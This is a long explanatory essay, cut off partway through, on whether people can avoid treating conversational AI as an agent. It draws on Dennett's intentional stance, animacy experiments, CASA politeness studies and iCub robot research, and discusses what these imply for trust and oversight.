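# Can People Avoid Treating AI Systems as Agents? The Intentional Stance, Trust and Oversight

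## What is the intentional stance, and what would avoiding it mean?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) developed the idea from the early 1970s onward. "Intentional" here is a philosophers' term for the way a mental state is about something, as a belief about the weather is about the weather, and does not mean "on purpose". Dennett took the term from the German philosopher Franz Brentano. People take the intentional stance toward one another all the time, toward their pets, and often toward machines.

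People now talk with chatbots every day, and many psychologists and philosophers hold that people can hardly help taking the intentional stance toward a program that converses. If they are right, this habit may affect how much people trust these programs, whom they blame when something goes wrong, and how well they supervise the programs.

### Three stances toward a chess computer

Dennett's usual example was a chess-playing computer. Suppose its human opponent has left a knight where the computer can capture it, and wants to know whether the computer will do so. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict this.

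The opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's move from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, tracing the electrical effects of the last keystroke through every circuit to the machine's reply. This would work in principle, but in practice there are far too many variables. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they see that the machine is unplugged and predict that it will do nothing.

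From the design stance, the opponent ignores the chess computer's materials and predicts its next move from what its makers built it to do. Someone who had the program could work out the move by following its instructions. A designer may think in terms of routines that generate and test strategies, or in finer detail, in terms of transistors and switches. At either level, the prediction holds only if nothing breaks. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

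That leaves the intentional stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the procedure in four steps, which run as follows for the knight:

1. Treat the computer as a rational agent. In chess this means only that it picks moves well suited to its goals.
2. Work out the beliefs it ought to have. Dennett's rule is to attribute every truth that bears on the system's interests and that its experience so far has put within reach. The computer has a record of every move, so it ought to "know" where the pieces stand, and that capturing the knight begins a line of play in which it loses a rook.
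3. Work out the desires it ought to have. It "wants" to win, and therefore to keep its rook.
4. Predict the action that serves those desires, given those beliefs. The computer will leave the knight alone.

The opponent has reached an answer without opening the machine or reading its program. One starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as the agent makes errors. Attributing a false belief to the agent requires a separate explanation, usually of how true beliefs led to it. The intentional stance is also riskier than the other methods. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions, while an intentional-stance prediction also fails whenever the program plays worse than a rational player would.

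In 1971 Dennett presented the intentional stance as a free choice. A person can always decline to treat a chess computer as an agent "and accept its checkmates", and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing its hardware. In 1981 he described people's use of the intentional stance to predict one another as "habitual and effortless". The dispute is over whether people still have a free choice when the machine talks.

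### Real patterns and the realist reply

Dennett became more willing over time to say that a computer people can predict in this way has beliefs. In 1971 he wrote that, by his definition, such systems need only behave in ways that people can predict by ascribing beliefs to them, and need not really have beliefs. By *True Believers* he held that anything is a believer in the full sense if the strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. The philosopher Stephen Stich notes in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to think it "a tactical error" to have called his view instrumentalism, the doctrine that a theory's terms are useful tools and need not name anything real.

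In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that successful predictors pick up on real patterns in the data. A picture made of 900 black and white dots can be described by listing every dot, and this "bit map" takes 900 bits. If the picture shows alternating black and white bars with some stray dots, it takes fewer bits to give the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anybody has found that description. Noise weakens a pattern gradually. If a fraction p of the dots is flipped at random, the shortest list of exceptions takes on average about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The list takes about 73 bits at 1% noise and about 730 at 25%. At 50% it takes the full 900, so no pattern remains.

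Dennett argued that describing behaviour in terms of beliefs compresses it in the same way. He imagined a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. An observer could predict this computer perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Another observer, who recognised that it was playing chess, could approximate those predictions by working out White's best move. This shortcut is imprecise, and Dennett estimated that in ordinary chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. Still, a person could profit by betting on its predictions, whereas nobody has profited by betting on astrology.

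Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who pressed the realist reply hardest, thought that predictive success of this kind is not enough to show that a thing has beliefs. *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (Dennett, 1988) summarises the position Dennett opposed, which is that beliefs and desires are real states with definite contents that help cause behaviour. On Fodor's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, to believe that it is raining is to have an inner representation with that content, available for reasoning and planning. A thing could then behave just as if it had a belief without having one, because it lacked the right inner states.

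*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) retells Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally produces the same outputs from the same inputs through a different computation. Every belief that helps an observer predict Mary's behaviour helps equally with Ruth's and Sally's, so the intentional stance gives no reason to distinguish between them. A realist of Fodor's kind would want to examine Sally's internal processes before granting her the same beliefs.

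In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore disputed the link between prediction and explanation. Sailors on the Atlantic coast of the United States reliably predict a south-west wind in fair summer weather, though few of them know what causes it. A chess player who always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, is also predictable, and his opponent doesn't need a theory of his reasoning or an assumption that it is rational. Fodor and Lepore were arguing against Dennett's claim that such predictions presuppose rationality, but their distinction applies more broadly. What a person must assume to predict a thing can differ from what is true of its causes.

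Dennett responded by separating the claim that behaviour contains a pattern which talk of beliefs describes from the claim that a matching pattern of structures in the brain produces it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his position for readers interested in AI safety, quotes him as treating the first claim as confirmed beyond doubt and the second as open. *Real Patterns* adds a reason to separate them, which is that an orderly pattern can arise from a great many small causes, none of which resembles it. Dennett also accepted the awkward consequence that two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same person and predict equally well over the long run, with no deeper fact to settle which of them is right. Fodor held that there is such a fact, even if nobody can discover it.

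Successful predictions cannot settle the dispute between Dennett and Fodor, because both philosophers expect them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind largely accept the view that beliefs involve inner representations, though they disagree about what form these take. Which side one takes determines what evidence would help show whether a particular machine has beliefs. Dennett would look at the machine's behavior, while Fodor would look at the internal states that produce it.

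### What people attribute to a chatbot

A large language model, or "model" for short, is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to continue a text, and then usually train further to act as an assistant. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) points out that the model behind the first version of ChatGPT differed from its predecessors mainly because its developers had tuned it for conversation, so that people with no skill in writing prompts could talk to it. It was no major advance in raw ability. Conversation matters because Dennett's procedure involves working out what something wants, and speech is evidence of that. A chess computer's opponent has to infer its goals from the rules of the game, but among people the best evidence of what somebody wants is a plain statement. Dennett observed in *True Believers* that such statements let others attribute far more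 specific desires than they could guess from behaviour. Nobody would think a creature wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette, for example, unless it could order one. A language model produces such statements in the first person and on almost any subject, whether or not it has any desires.

Psychologists use the term mind perception for people's judgements about what mental capacities a thing has. They usually group these capacities into two dimensions: agency, which includes planning and reasoning, and experience, which includes feeling and consciousness. A player who rates a chess computer high on agency and at zero on experience can still take the intentional stance towards it, because Dennett defined the stance without reference to consciousness. He conceded that the stance is a sort of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something non-human. He thought it an innocent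 sort because it attributes only rationality, perception and action, and not human feelings and foibles.

Some people who talk with language models go further. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's model LaMDA was conscious, and he even sought legal representation for its interests. This was a claim about experience, and Lemoine fairly clearly meant it, since he took risks that few people would take for a game. Others who speak of a chatbot's moods may not mean it literally. Shevlin calls this ironic attribution and distinguishes it from unironic or sincere attribution, which the person would stand by on reflection. A reader who puzzles over a character's motives in a novel is attributing them ironically, while an owner who says that the dog is anxious about the thunder is sincere. Many users of companion chatbots are harder to place because they are half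 playful or unsure whether they mean it.

Surveys separate these people only roughly. In one study that Shevlin cites, about two-thirds of the sample gave ChatGPT some probability above zero of having conscious experiences. That group could include respondents who answered "one per cent", which hardly amounts to attributing a mind. In another study, of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third reported having at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. This is closer to sincere attribution, though the belief may have been brief. Both questions were about experience, so neither would identify users who attribute only beliefs and goals to a chatbot.

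### Four senses of avoidance

A resolution not to treat a chatbot as an agent could be about what a person feels, believes, says or does. In the table, "the pull" means the tendency to take the intentional stance toward a system without choosing to.

| Sense | The person avoids the stance by | The person fails by |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | not feeling the pull at all | having the impression, unbidden, that somebody is there |
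| Belief | not sincerely believing that the system has a mind | holding, on reflection, that it does |
| Description | not using mental terms for the system | saying that it "knows", "wants" or "is confused" |
| Conduct | not acting toward it as toward an agent | bargaining with it, taking its word, resenting it |

People can avoid believing that an AI system has beliefs and desires, however often they ironically say it does and even if they feel a strong pull to believe it, just as a filmgoer can flinch at a monster without believing it is in the room.

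It is easy to avoid intentional words while still taking the intentional stance. Dennett remarked in *Intentional Systems* that calling the things one ascribes to a chess computer beliefs, information complexes or "Intentional whatnots" makes no difference to the calculation, so the prediction is the same. An engineer who writes "goal specification" where others would write "desire" may still be taking the stance. People also use intentional words without taking the stance, as when a technician says that the printer "doesn't want to connect" and goes straight to the cable.

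Conduct needs more care, because people can act on what a machine produces without treating it as an agent. Acting on a system's output is reliance, whatever one feels or says about the system, and people rely on calculators every day. Whether they are treating the system as an agent depends on why they accept its output. Someone who accepts a figure because the program has a good record on such sums is using a tool, but someone who accepts it because the program "promised" to be careful is treating the program as an agent. Strasser and Wilby's *The AI-Stance* draws a related distinction between taking a stance toward a system as an observer and taking it toward a partner in an interaction. A researcher who reads transcripts may describe a model in mental terms without ever interacting with it, while a customer typing to the same model is interacting with it, however she would describe it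 afterwards.

A hypothetical case shows how someone can avoid the stance in one of the four senses but not in the others. Nadia, a bookkeeper, uses a chatbot to draft letters to clients. She has read about how language models work and would readily tell a colleague that the program has no mind, so she avoids the stance in belief. But when a reply opens with an apology for an earlier mistake, she briefly feels sympathy and types "no problem" without thinking. She tells her colleague that the chatbot "thinks the client is in Scotland". With some effort she could say instead that the draft presupposes a Scottish address, but this would change nothing in her work. Later she instructs the chatbot to check every date against the invoices. The reply is that all the dates are correct, and she sends the letter without looking. She would do the same with a human assistant she trusted, but then she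 would have some history to go on. The chatbot's assurance is just more generated text, and she has no idea how often such assurances are true.

Researchers who used a questionnaire about whether chatbots have minds would count Nadia among the people who do not treat them as agents. If they looked at a log of which letters she checked, they might conclude the opposite. Both would be accurate measurements, one of her stated beliefs and the other of her behavior.

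Her colleague, by contrast, half suspects that the chatbot feels something, and says so freely. He also thinks of it as clever, eager to please and careless, so he checks every date himself. He has failed to avoid the stance in all four senses, yet the dates in his letters are correct. People can treat a machine as an agent without trusting it, just as they can be wary of other people.

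## Why might the pull be impossible to resist?

Nadia typed "no problem" to a program that she firmly believed had no mind. Many writers think that almost anyone would do something similar. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, puts the claim strongly, writing of an "instinctive propensity" to infer mental states in anything that can hold a conversation. The argument for this view draws on work in several fields, and its steps fit together as follows:

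1. People see agents in things that are not agents, and slight cues are enough to make them do so.
2. They do this automatically, because human ancestors who overlooked a real agent paid more dearly than those who imagined one.
3. Responsive communication is among the strongest of these cues, and people react to it from infancy.
4. Knowing that the cue is misleading does not stop the reaction.
5. Language models supply the cue in every reply.
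6. Therefore, people who converse with a language model cannot help taking the intentional stance toward it.

### Moving shapes

The classic evidence that slight cues are enough is a silent film about two and a half minutes long. Heider and Simmel made the film, described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), by cutting a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and moving them a little between exposures. The only other object on the screen is a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. The triangles collide several times while the disc moves into the rectangle. The large triangle follows it in, and later chases the other two shapes around the outside. After they leave, the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

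The experimenters showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people, but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

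Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 students, to interpret the shapes as persons, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. They showed the film backwards to a third group, of 44, and all but two again saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. Only the first group can show that people take the intentional stance unprompted, since the experimenters asked the others what kind of person each shape was. The later groups' answers are more useful for showing what the interpretations depended on. For example, sudden impacts suggested a fight, and the small triangle and the disc seemed to be allies because they arrived, moved and left together.

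It is less clear that the first group had no choice. When Heider and Simmel listed the scenes of their own film, they too wrote that one shape "chases" another, because a geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Dennett saw talk of beliefs as useful for the same reason: it compresses a description of behaviour. A student who wanted to report the film briefly had a good reason to use such words, and nobody had asked her to avoid them. Her report also does not show that she believed a cardboard shape was angry.

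Later studies support the idea that the reaction depends on particular cues. Many researchers had reused the 1944 film, so *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested for the same reaction with 32 new videos and 66 viewers. The review *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that newer animations, lasting 13 to 23 seconds, can tell stories without conflict. Another common test uses pairs of triangles that move in different ways, including one in which they bounce around without interacting. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* explains that viewers' use of words for intentions varies with the type of movement.

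Parovel (2023) reviews this field in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* and concludes that the impression of life in moving shapes is fast, automatic and irresistible. She thinks it may come from specialised visual processes that evolved to detect living things. That would be good evidence that people react automatically, but a text chatbot gives these processes little lifelike motion to respond to, so the argument needs separate evidence about language.

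### The evolutionary explanation

In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, the psychologist Madeline Reinecke gives the standard account of why people might see agents where there are none. Somebody on the African savanna hears a rustle in the grass, which could be a predator or the wind. Running from the wind wastes a little effort, whereas ignoring a predator can be fatal. Evolution would therefore have favoured people who assumed the rustle was a predator.

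A short calculation shows how strong this bias could be. Let p be the probability that the rustle is a predator, M the harm from ignoring a predator and F the harm from fleeing the wind. Fleeing is better whenever p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M). If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1%. Someone who always fled at that threshold would be wrong 99 times out of 100 and would still be following the best policy. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) traces this reasoning to error management theory, which deals with judgements where one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other. Its best-known illustration is the smoke detector, which people set to go off too often because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm from burnt toast.

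The theory has several weaknesses as an explanation of how people react to chatbots. It explains why a person should run from a rustle in the grass, but she can run without believing that a lion made it. It also applies only when she is unsure of the cause. Once she sees that the wind is moving the grass, she can stop running, so the theory gives no reason to expect the false alarm to continue. Chatbot users often have no doubt about what is producing the text. Macrine similarly objects that the standard account explains why the reaction is immediate but not why it persists in users who know that the system has no mind. Researchers also disagree about whether the brain has a dedicated mechanism for detecting agents. Macrine prefers a more recent view, that the bias comes from the brain's general use of prior expectations to interpret unclear input.

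### Conversation as a sign of an agent

Reinecke uses research on infants to help connect the case of rustling grass to that of chatbots. Babies who cannot yet talk already take communication as a sign that something is an agent. In experiments that compare signs, the ability to communicate often influences them more than physical resemblance to a typical agent. Macrine cites the same line of research and reports that infants will treat an object that looks nothing like a human as an agent if it takes turns as a speaker would, but not if its behaviour lacks that structure. Reinecke suggests that infants make this link because communication only makes sense between agents. She concludes that the link may be hard, perhaps impossible, to override.

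The infant studies make it unlikely that people's reaction to chatbots is just a recent habit of speech. However, they do not show whether people can resist it, because infants know too little about machines to correct their first impression. People do revise some early expectations. Children learn, for example, that a recorded voice on the telephone cannot hear them.

Another reason to think people can't resist the pull is that understanding a conversation may require the intentional stance. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her sister is coming to Leeds, and the chatbot replies, "Does she eat fish?" The user knows that "she" is the sister. According to Worden, people work out what such words refer to by keeping track of a common ground, a shared understanding of the situation that includes what each party knows and wants. To follow the reply, the user has to model the chatbot as something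 that knows about the visit and wants to know what her sister eats. If that is right, the user could not drop the intentional stance and still follow the conversation.

Worden's further claim, that people come to believe in the mental states they infer, does not follow from his account of conversation. Readers of a novel also keep track of what its characters know in order to follow the dialogue, and following a chatbot's replies may likewise require only ironic attribution, without belief.

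### Differences between people and situations

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) observed that anthropomorphism is common but "not invariant", and proposed three factors to explain when people do it. If anything that converses set off this reaction in everyone, it would vary little from person to person.

They call one of these factors elicited agent knowledge. People reason about unfamiliar things with whatever knowledge comes to mind and seems to apply, often their knowledge of human beings. A program that writes "I think" makes this knowledge seem highly applicable. The second factor is effectance motivation, the wish to explain and understand what other agents do. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the three psychologists, traces this idea to a 1959 account of people's desire to control, predict and understand their surroundings. The intentional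 stance is clearly useful to someone who depends on a program but cannot see how it works. The third factor, sociality motivation, is the desire for social contact, which is strongest in people who lack such contact.

By this theory, a lonely person trying to make sense of a talkative companion app should feel the pull strongly, while someone with plenty of company who uses a familiar program for a routine task may hardly notice it. There are signs of cultural differences too. Shevlin notes that in the survey of seventy countries described earlier, Arabic-speaking respondents were much more sceptical about machine consciousness than others, and Southern Europeans were more open to it. But the survey asked what people believed, so respondents may have felt much the same pull and drawn different conclusions.

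Such differences suggest that conversation does not affect everyone equally, but they do not show that anyone can resist the pull at will. A person cannot simply decide to stop being lonely or to forget what she knows about human beings, so the pull could vary greatly from person to person and still be involuntary in everyone who feels it.

### Why knowing better might not help

Macrine tries to explain why the reaction survives correction, which the older theories leave unexplained. She argues that throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive communication came only from living bodies, which had to keep themselves alive, could suffer harm and persisted over time. People could therefore treat the signs of an agent as proof of one. In her view, language models are the first things to produce the full set of signs without a living body. She calls the resulting misreading the Embodied Hijack.

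Puppets, masks, recorded voices and books seem to be exceptions. Macrine replies that a living person is behind each of them, and that none of them sustains a conversation in real time and adjusts to what the listener says. An early human who met something that did both could safely conclude that it was alive.

She explains the persistence with a theory that the brain works by prediction, constantly guessing at the causes of what it senses. In Bayesian terms, the odds that an agent is present, given the evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is with an agent than without one. When the evidence is fluent talk, the evolved expectation of an agent is so strong that the brain is nearly certain to infer one.

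But a strong expectation alone cannot explain why the pull persists. A reliable statement that the speaker is a language model is also evidence, and a brain that weighed all its evidence together would eventually change its guess. Macrine therefore assumes that such knowledge does not reach the level at which the brain infers an agent. Most of the explanation depends on this assumption, and she acknowledges that she has offered a conceptual sketch, not yet a quantitative model.

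The expectation might also have a more recent origin than she supposes. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people rely on a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language comes from a mind, since for most of history such language was overwhelmingly associated with human speakers. People could learn that rule within a single lifetime. Adults who spent years exchanging messages with friends before chatbots were common had excellent evidence that a sensible reply on a screen came from a person. If they learned the expectation this way, children who grow up with chatbots may never acquire it, and the adults might gradually lose it.

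Macrine states what evidence would count against her hypothesis, and some of it would help to separate these two explanations.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Users continue to feel that an agent is present after they learn that the system has no mind | Long-term users attribute less agency to models over time, even during live conversation |
| The reaction grows as systems become more fluent and responsive | More capable systems produce the same reaction or a weaker one |
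| The reaction does not depend on what users believe about the system | People whose beliefs about AI change attribute fewer mental states to it during conversation |

Macrine also proposes an experiment in which participants would use two systems that run on the same model. One would give plain text, and the other would add a synthetic voice and speak of itself in the first person. Participants would first be told, and confirm, that neither system is conscious or understands anything. During the conversations, the researchers would measure how quickly participants corrected or excused an error, how much personal information they disclosed and whether they followed advice. Afterwards, they would ask participants whether each system has a mind. Macrine predicts that participants would describe the two systems alike but treat the one that speaks aloud more like a person. If their behaviour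 matched their stated beliefs, or did not differ between the systems, that would be evidence against her view.

A positive result would not by itself show that people took the voice for an agent. They might disclose more to a voice because talking is easier than typing, or follow spoken advice because they cannot reread it and spot the flaw. The words participants used toward the system would be better evidence, particularly if they apologised to it or asked what it wanted.

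### ELIZA and products built to seem human

People reacted in this way to a far simpler program than any language model. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, which searched a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it by fixed rules. It could turn a statement beginning "I am" into a question beginning "How long have you been". Its best-known version played a psychotherapist. Capraro notes that users credited the program with understanding and empathy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

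The secretary's request is weaker evidence than it may seem, because she might have wanted privacy for the same reason people want it when they write a diary. Even so, ELIZA makes it doubtful that a system needs anything like a modern model's fluency to be treated as a listener. Macrine limits her hypothesis to systems that can sustain a rich conversation, and expects simple chatbots to produce the effect only in part. ELIZA's success may have owed a good deal to Weizenbaum's choice of a role that suited the program. Patients expect a therapist to say little and to turn their statements into questions, so users could take very limited output as a sign of attention.

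Developers now design AI systems on a commercial scale so that people reliably respond to them as human. Shevlin calls such systems "anthropomimetic". For most of the history of AI, chatbots were a specialised sideline, and the best-known systems before language models played board games, translated text or recognised faces. Companion apps such as Replika, by contrast, combine first-person pronouns and emotional language with features meant to build a relationship. A user who wants to keep some distance has to keep suppressing social reflexes that the makers built the product to trigger. This is one of Shevlin's reasons for doubting that people can treat these systems simply as fiction.

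Plainer assistants can have a similar effect. Shevlin mentions the television producer Rob Burley, who wrote in the *Times* about his intense friendship with "Tom", an instance of Anthropic's assistant Claude that had claimed to be sentient. In the survey of seventy countries, a gradual change in a chatbot's tone or unprompted questions that suggested curiosity seemed to give people an impression of consciousness more than simple statements of empathy did.

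The argument's conclusion is too broad, because people respond to a product and not to a language model as such. Macrine compares a chat window that has a persona with a code-completion tool that runs on the same model and inserts lines of code. She expects the chat window to draw people into treating it as an agent, but expects the tool mostly not to do so. Reinecke holds developers responsible for choices such as whether a model calls itself "I". If a company has tuned a product to make users feel that somebody is there, their strong reaction to it is poor evidence that every conversational machine would affect them as much.

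### A visual illusion that need not fool anyone

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in small arrowheads, which point outward on one line and inward on the other. The line with inward-pointing heads looks longer, even after viewers have measured both lines and however hard they try to see them as equal. But a carpenter who knows the illusion can still cut two boards to the same length. So even an impression that people can't control or correct need not lead to a false belief or a mistake.

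Parovel's account of moving shapes fits this pattern closely, and Macrine describes chatbot users in much the same way, as knowing that nobody is there while still experiencing somebody. But a chatbot user is in a harder position than the carpenter in some respects. The carpenter can check with a ruler, whereas philosophers do not agree on what would show that a machine has beliefs. He also needs to check only once, while each new reply in a conversation renews the user's impression, sometimes for hours and often while the user is thinking about something else.

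Of the four senses of avoidance, the argument most clearly casts doubt on whether people can avoid the feeling that an AI system is an agent. If its premises hold, many people who use a humanlike chatbot will have the impression that somebody is there, whether they want it or not. The argument does not show that they must believe it. Macrine's hypothesis even presupposes that they need not, because she wants to explain the reactions of people who sincerely deny that the system has a mind.

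Avoiding mental terms seems laborious but possible. One of Heider and Simmel's students described nearly the whole film without them, though nobody had asked her to. An engineer with a reason to avoid them could describe a chatbot the same way, but the sentences would be longer.

Conduct is harder to judge, because the argument does not show how often the feeling affects what people do. The carpenter avoids a mistake only if he remembers to pick up the ruler. Nadia could have checked the dates against the invoices in a few minutes, but the reply sounded as if it came from a colleague who had already checked them.

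## Do people treat machines as agents even when they know better?

Nadia is hypothetical, but since the early 1990s researchers have put real people in much the same position. The participants know they are dealing with a machine, and the researchers record how they treat it, how they explain its actions, how they play games against it, or whether they think it is conscious. How strongly people seem to treat the machine as an agent depends a good deal on which of these the researchers measure.

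### Politeness and favours

Students usually give a teacher kinder answers about how well she taught when she asks them herself than when a stranger asks. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues tested whether people would show a computer the same courtesy.

In the first experiment in *Are people polite to computers?*, students who used computers every day read 20 facts about American culture on a computer, which then gave them a 12-question test. The program told every student that eight answers were right, and it praised its own teaching. It had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer", never "I". The students then rated its performance (procedure described in Heyselaar, 2023, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*). Those who typed their ratings into the same computer gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used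 an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. Each group had only ten students, but a second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, found the same pattern.

Nass's group also measured how hard people would work for a computer. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 76 people looked for information with the help of a computer, which gave half of them very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. Either that computer or a different one then asked each person to do as many colour comparisons as they liked, to help it build a better screen palette. People who had received good help did an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them, but only 5.9 for an identical one that had not. They also worked longer for the helpful computer (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. People who had received poor help made more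 mistakes when they worked for the computer that had given it than when they worked for a different one.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that people "mindlessly apply" social rules to computers. In their view, habits such as politeness are so well practised that a few social cues trigger them. They rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation because they took it to mean a conscious belief that the machine has human characteristics, which participants denied holding. If they were right, people can treat a machine as an agent without believing that it is one.

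Even so, a social habit doesn't amount to taking the intentional stance. Someone who walks into a lamppost can say "sorry" without thinking that it wants anything. The students may likewise have been polite to the computer without using beliefs or desires to predict what it would do.

It is also doubtful that the politeness effect still exists. Heyselaar ran the first direct replication, with 132 people at a Dutch university, and both groups rated the computer 5.7 on average. The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect about a third the size of the original, so the replication is unlikely to have missed an effect as large as the original by chance. The original result may have been a fluke, which is easy to get with ten people per group, or people may have changed since then.

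Heyselaar thinks that people have changed, since a computer that commented on its user's performance was a novelty in the early 1990s but no longer was by 2022. Other researchers had found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Heyselaar argues that the technology was still novel in the experiments that found an effect. This is hard to test, because one can usually find a reason to call a technology novel once the result is known, and few people had much experience of chatbots in 2003, when the chatbot study found no effect. Heyselaar also mentions the possibility that participants were polite to both machines because people now assume that computers share data over the internet.

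The replication counts against the strongest version of the theory, unless participants were polite to both computers. Byron Reeves and Nass had written that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media", and that evolution had not had time to change this. Thirty more years is far too short for evolution to have removed the response. The replication is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the experimenters deliberately removed nearly every human touch from their program. A language model that chats in the first person supplies many of the cues they left out.

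### Explaining a robot's actions

A more direct approach is to offer people a mental and a mechanical explanation of the same event and see which they prefer. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, built a test of this kind around iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. It has 34 scenes, each told in three photographs. Below the photographs is a slider with a mental explanation at one end and a mechanical one at the other. These are some of the choices, slightly shortened:

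| Scene | Mental explanation | Mechanical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| iCub leans toward an opponent's cards while he looks away | It was trying to cheat | It lost its balance for a moment |
| A girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her | It understood that she wanted the ball | It tracked her hand movements |
| iCub receives three coins and looks at them | It thinks it deserves more | It is counting |
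| iCub gazes at a ball that lies among other shapes | It likes round objects | It sorts objects by shape |

The researchers gave the test online to 106 Italian speakers and scored each answer from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental). The average was 40.73, somewhat on the mechanical side of the midpoint, and individual averages had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 (69.7%) leaned toward mechanical explanations overall and 27 (30.3%) toward mental ones.

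Answers clustered toward the two ends of the slider, so an average near 40 mostly reflects a mixture of firm mental and firm mechanical choices. Averages for the 34 scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, and only nine were above 50. In eight of those nine, iCub was with one other person. Scenes with one other person averaged about 54, against about 35 for scenes in which iCub was alone. Marchesi and colleagues did not find that the number of people in a scene explained how answers varied together, and the two scenes with two people scored low. Still, a mental explanation may plausibly seem more natural when the robot has somebody to cheat or help. The researchers may also have written more persuasive mental explanations for those scenes.

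If people took the intentional stance toward humanlike machines by default, we would expect most answers to fall on the mental side. The researchers concluded more modestly that people sometimes take the stance toward robots. They supported this statistically by showing that the average differed significantly from 0. This test is very easy to pass, because the average could be 0 only if every participant had pushed the slider all the way to the mechanical end in every scene.

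The test measures how people describe the robot, and it gives them plenty of time to answer. Someone might immediately see iCub as cheating, remember that it is a robot, and then choose the explanation about balance. In that case, the intentional stance would be a default that people correct before they answer. Correcting it should take mental effort, which widens the pupils.

In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) measured the pupils of people taking the same test. Each participant watched a real iCub that appeared to be playing solitaire on a laptop in two sessions, and took half of the test after each. In one session the robot reproduced the varied head and eye movements of a human player, and in the other it repeated a single pattern. The 34 participants with usable data scored 43.62 on average, with a standard deviation of 17.26. Twelve leaned clearly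 toward mental explanations (averaging 62), nine toward mechanical ones (averaging 28), and 13 were in between.

If people had to suppress a mental explanation to choose a mechanical one, their pupils should have been wider when they chose the mechanical one. The study found no such general pattern. In the mechanical group, pupils were wider when the chosen explanation matched the behaviour the person had just watched (mechanical after the repetitive robot, mental after the humanlike one). In the mental group, pupils tended to be wider for mental explanations, but this was not statistically significant. The groups had nine and twelve people, so the results are weak evidence for any theory of what the effort was for, but they do not suggest that people were struggling to hold back the intentional stance.

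Watching the robot had a small effect. Average scores were almost identical after the humanlike session (43.44) and the machine-like one (43.80). Participants were slightly more likely to choose explanations that fitted the session, but only when the researchers left out the 13 people in between and reduced each answer to "mental" or "mechanical". People's existing leanings seem to have mattered more than what they had just seen.

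### Games, gazes and brain scans

In another kind of experiment, researchers keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what participants believe about the partner. This comes closer to testing whether knowing better keeps people from treating machines as agents.

*Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* (Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng, 2016) reviews several such experiments. In one, people in a brain scanner played rock-paper-scissors against what they thought was a person, a humanoid robot or a random number generator. In the rounds the researchers analysed, the opponent's moves always followed a fixed sequence. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is active when people reason about other minds, responded more to the supposed person than to the robot, and no more to the robot than to the random number generator. A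 similar experiment with a different game gave the same result.

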